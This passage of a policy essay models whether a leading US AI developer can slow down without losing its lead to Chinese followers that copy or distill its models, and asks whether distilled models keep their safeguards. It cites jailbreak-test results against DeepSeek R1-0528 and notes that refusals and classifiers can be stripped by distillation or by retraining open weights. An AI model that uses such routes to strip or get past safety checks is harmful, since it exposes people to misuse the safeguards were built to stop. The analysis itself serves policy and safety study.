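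Amodei thinks the lead over China limits the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore also wants tighter chip controls and measures against distillation.

This reasoning is too pessimistic if followers depend on copying, because a slower leader gives them less to copy. For the first case above, with a 4-point lead, the table compares a follower that keeps gaining 15 points a year whatever the leader does with one that gets 40% of its progress from copying the leader.

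| Leader's new pace, in points a year | Follower's pace never changes | Follower depends on copying |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | draws level after 16 months | stays 2 points behind |
| 10 | draws level after 10 months | stays 0.7 points behind |
| 7.5 | draws level after 6 months | draws level after 13 months |
| 0 (full pause) | draws level after 3 months | draws level after 4 months |

The leader keeps its lead as long as it improves faster than the follower could through its own research. The gap narrows until the follower slows to the leader's pace. If the leader's pace drops below 9 points a year, the pace of the follower's own research, the follower overtakes it and is no longer limited by copying.

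Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If those levels were 30 points away, the leader would reach them in two years at its old pace and in three at 10 points a year. In the right-hand column, then, a slowdown could delay them by a year while keeping the leader ahead, though by only about three weeks at the end.

The result depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. A 3.2-month lag is just as consistent with *h* = 12 and *d* = 0.75, where only a fifth of the progress comes from copying. In that case, a leader that slowed to 10 points a year would lose its lead after about 15 months. Both followers have the same lag, so measuring it can't show which one the leader faces.

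ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion from its own estimates. It says Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US developers so closely. It expects that limiting US companies' computing power, or their use of AI for research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a company back less than one might expect.

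ChinaTalk also considers a different kind of delay, in which US companies keep developing at full speed but test each model for another six months before releasing it. In the formula, this eventually adds the full six months to the follower's lag behind the best internal model, because the follower can copy only released models. But while the leader held back its next model, the follower would catch up with the previous one. The follower might then sell the best publicly available model for some months, which the leader would find hard to explain to its investors.

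In theory, blocking distillation gives the leader more room to slow down because it lowers the follower's pace. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend extending the US lead partly to allow more time to manage automated research, though they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. In the full report, IFP asks the Justice Department, trade regulators and Congress to help companies counter distillation. But followers who can no longer copy may do more research of their own. If blocked developers raised *h* from 9 to 12, a leader that had slowed to 10 points a year would lose its lead.

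Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. People in Washington told her that the US should get further ahead before slowing down, but when she asked how far, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China drives this view more than benchmark results do. Getting ahead by accelerating would also use up the time that a slowdown is supposed to provide. Tripling the leader's pace lengthens its lead from 3.2 to 6.4 months, but the level that was two years away is then only eight months away.

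Politics may settle the question first. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) describes the Chinese commerce ministry's response to Amodei's essay, in which he proposed global coordination and also asked Washington to keep chips from China. Amodei's third step needs Beijing's cooperation, but the measures he wants to protect the second step make that cooperation harder to get.

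### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic claims that models built through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If so, a slowdown by the leading developers would do less good than it seems, because their extra safety work would protect only their own models while the capabilities of those models continued to spread.

Copying is likely to lose some protections, because many of the strongest aren't in the model. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs in the classifiers that screen its requests (section 7). A distiller that collects Fable's answers doesn't copy those classifiers. It will probably also discard refusals, since they are useless as examples of coding or mathematics.

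Anthropic's *2028* cites tests by the US government's CAISI in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, but the paper also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than leading US models did. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

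These comparisons show that some Chinese models had weaker safeguards, but not that distillation was the cause. A developer that trained a model entirely on its own data and skipped safety training would get a similar result. Distillation can also pass on some of the teacher's caution. In a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, students trained on ChatGPT's conversations produced less toxic text than the models they started from. Whether a student refuses dangerous requests therefore depends largely on which replies the distiller keeps and what training it adds afterwards. The experiment proposed in section 6, with two copies of one base model, could also test this if it measured how often each copy refuses such requests.

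Publishing the weights probably matters more than how the developer trained the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its refusals away and run it without any classifier, even if its developer never queried Claude. thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let people publish any model they like and prevent catastrophic misuse. Such misuse is also the most serious objection to open weights, since access can't be withdrawn once a model turns out to be dangerous. The objection is much weaker for models that aren't dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

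Leaders could help reduce the loss of safeguards without stopping distillation by publishing their methods for testing models and blocking dangerous requests. This would give away less of their advantage than publishing their training methods, which they keep secret for commercial reasons. Followers would still have to spend computing power on the safeguards and accept that some customers would prefer a model without them.
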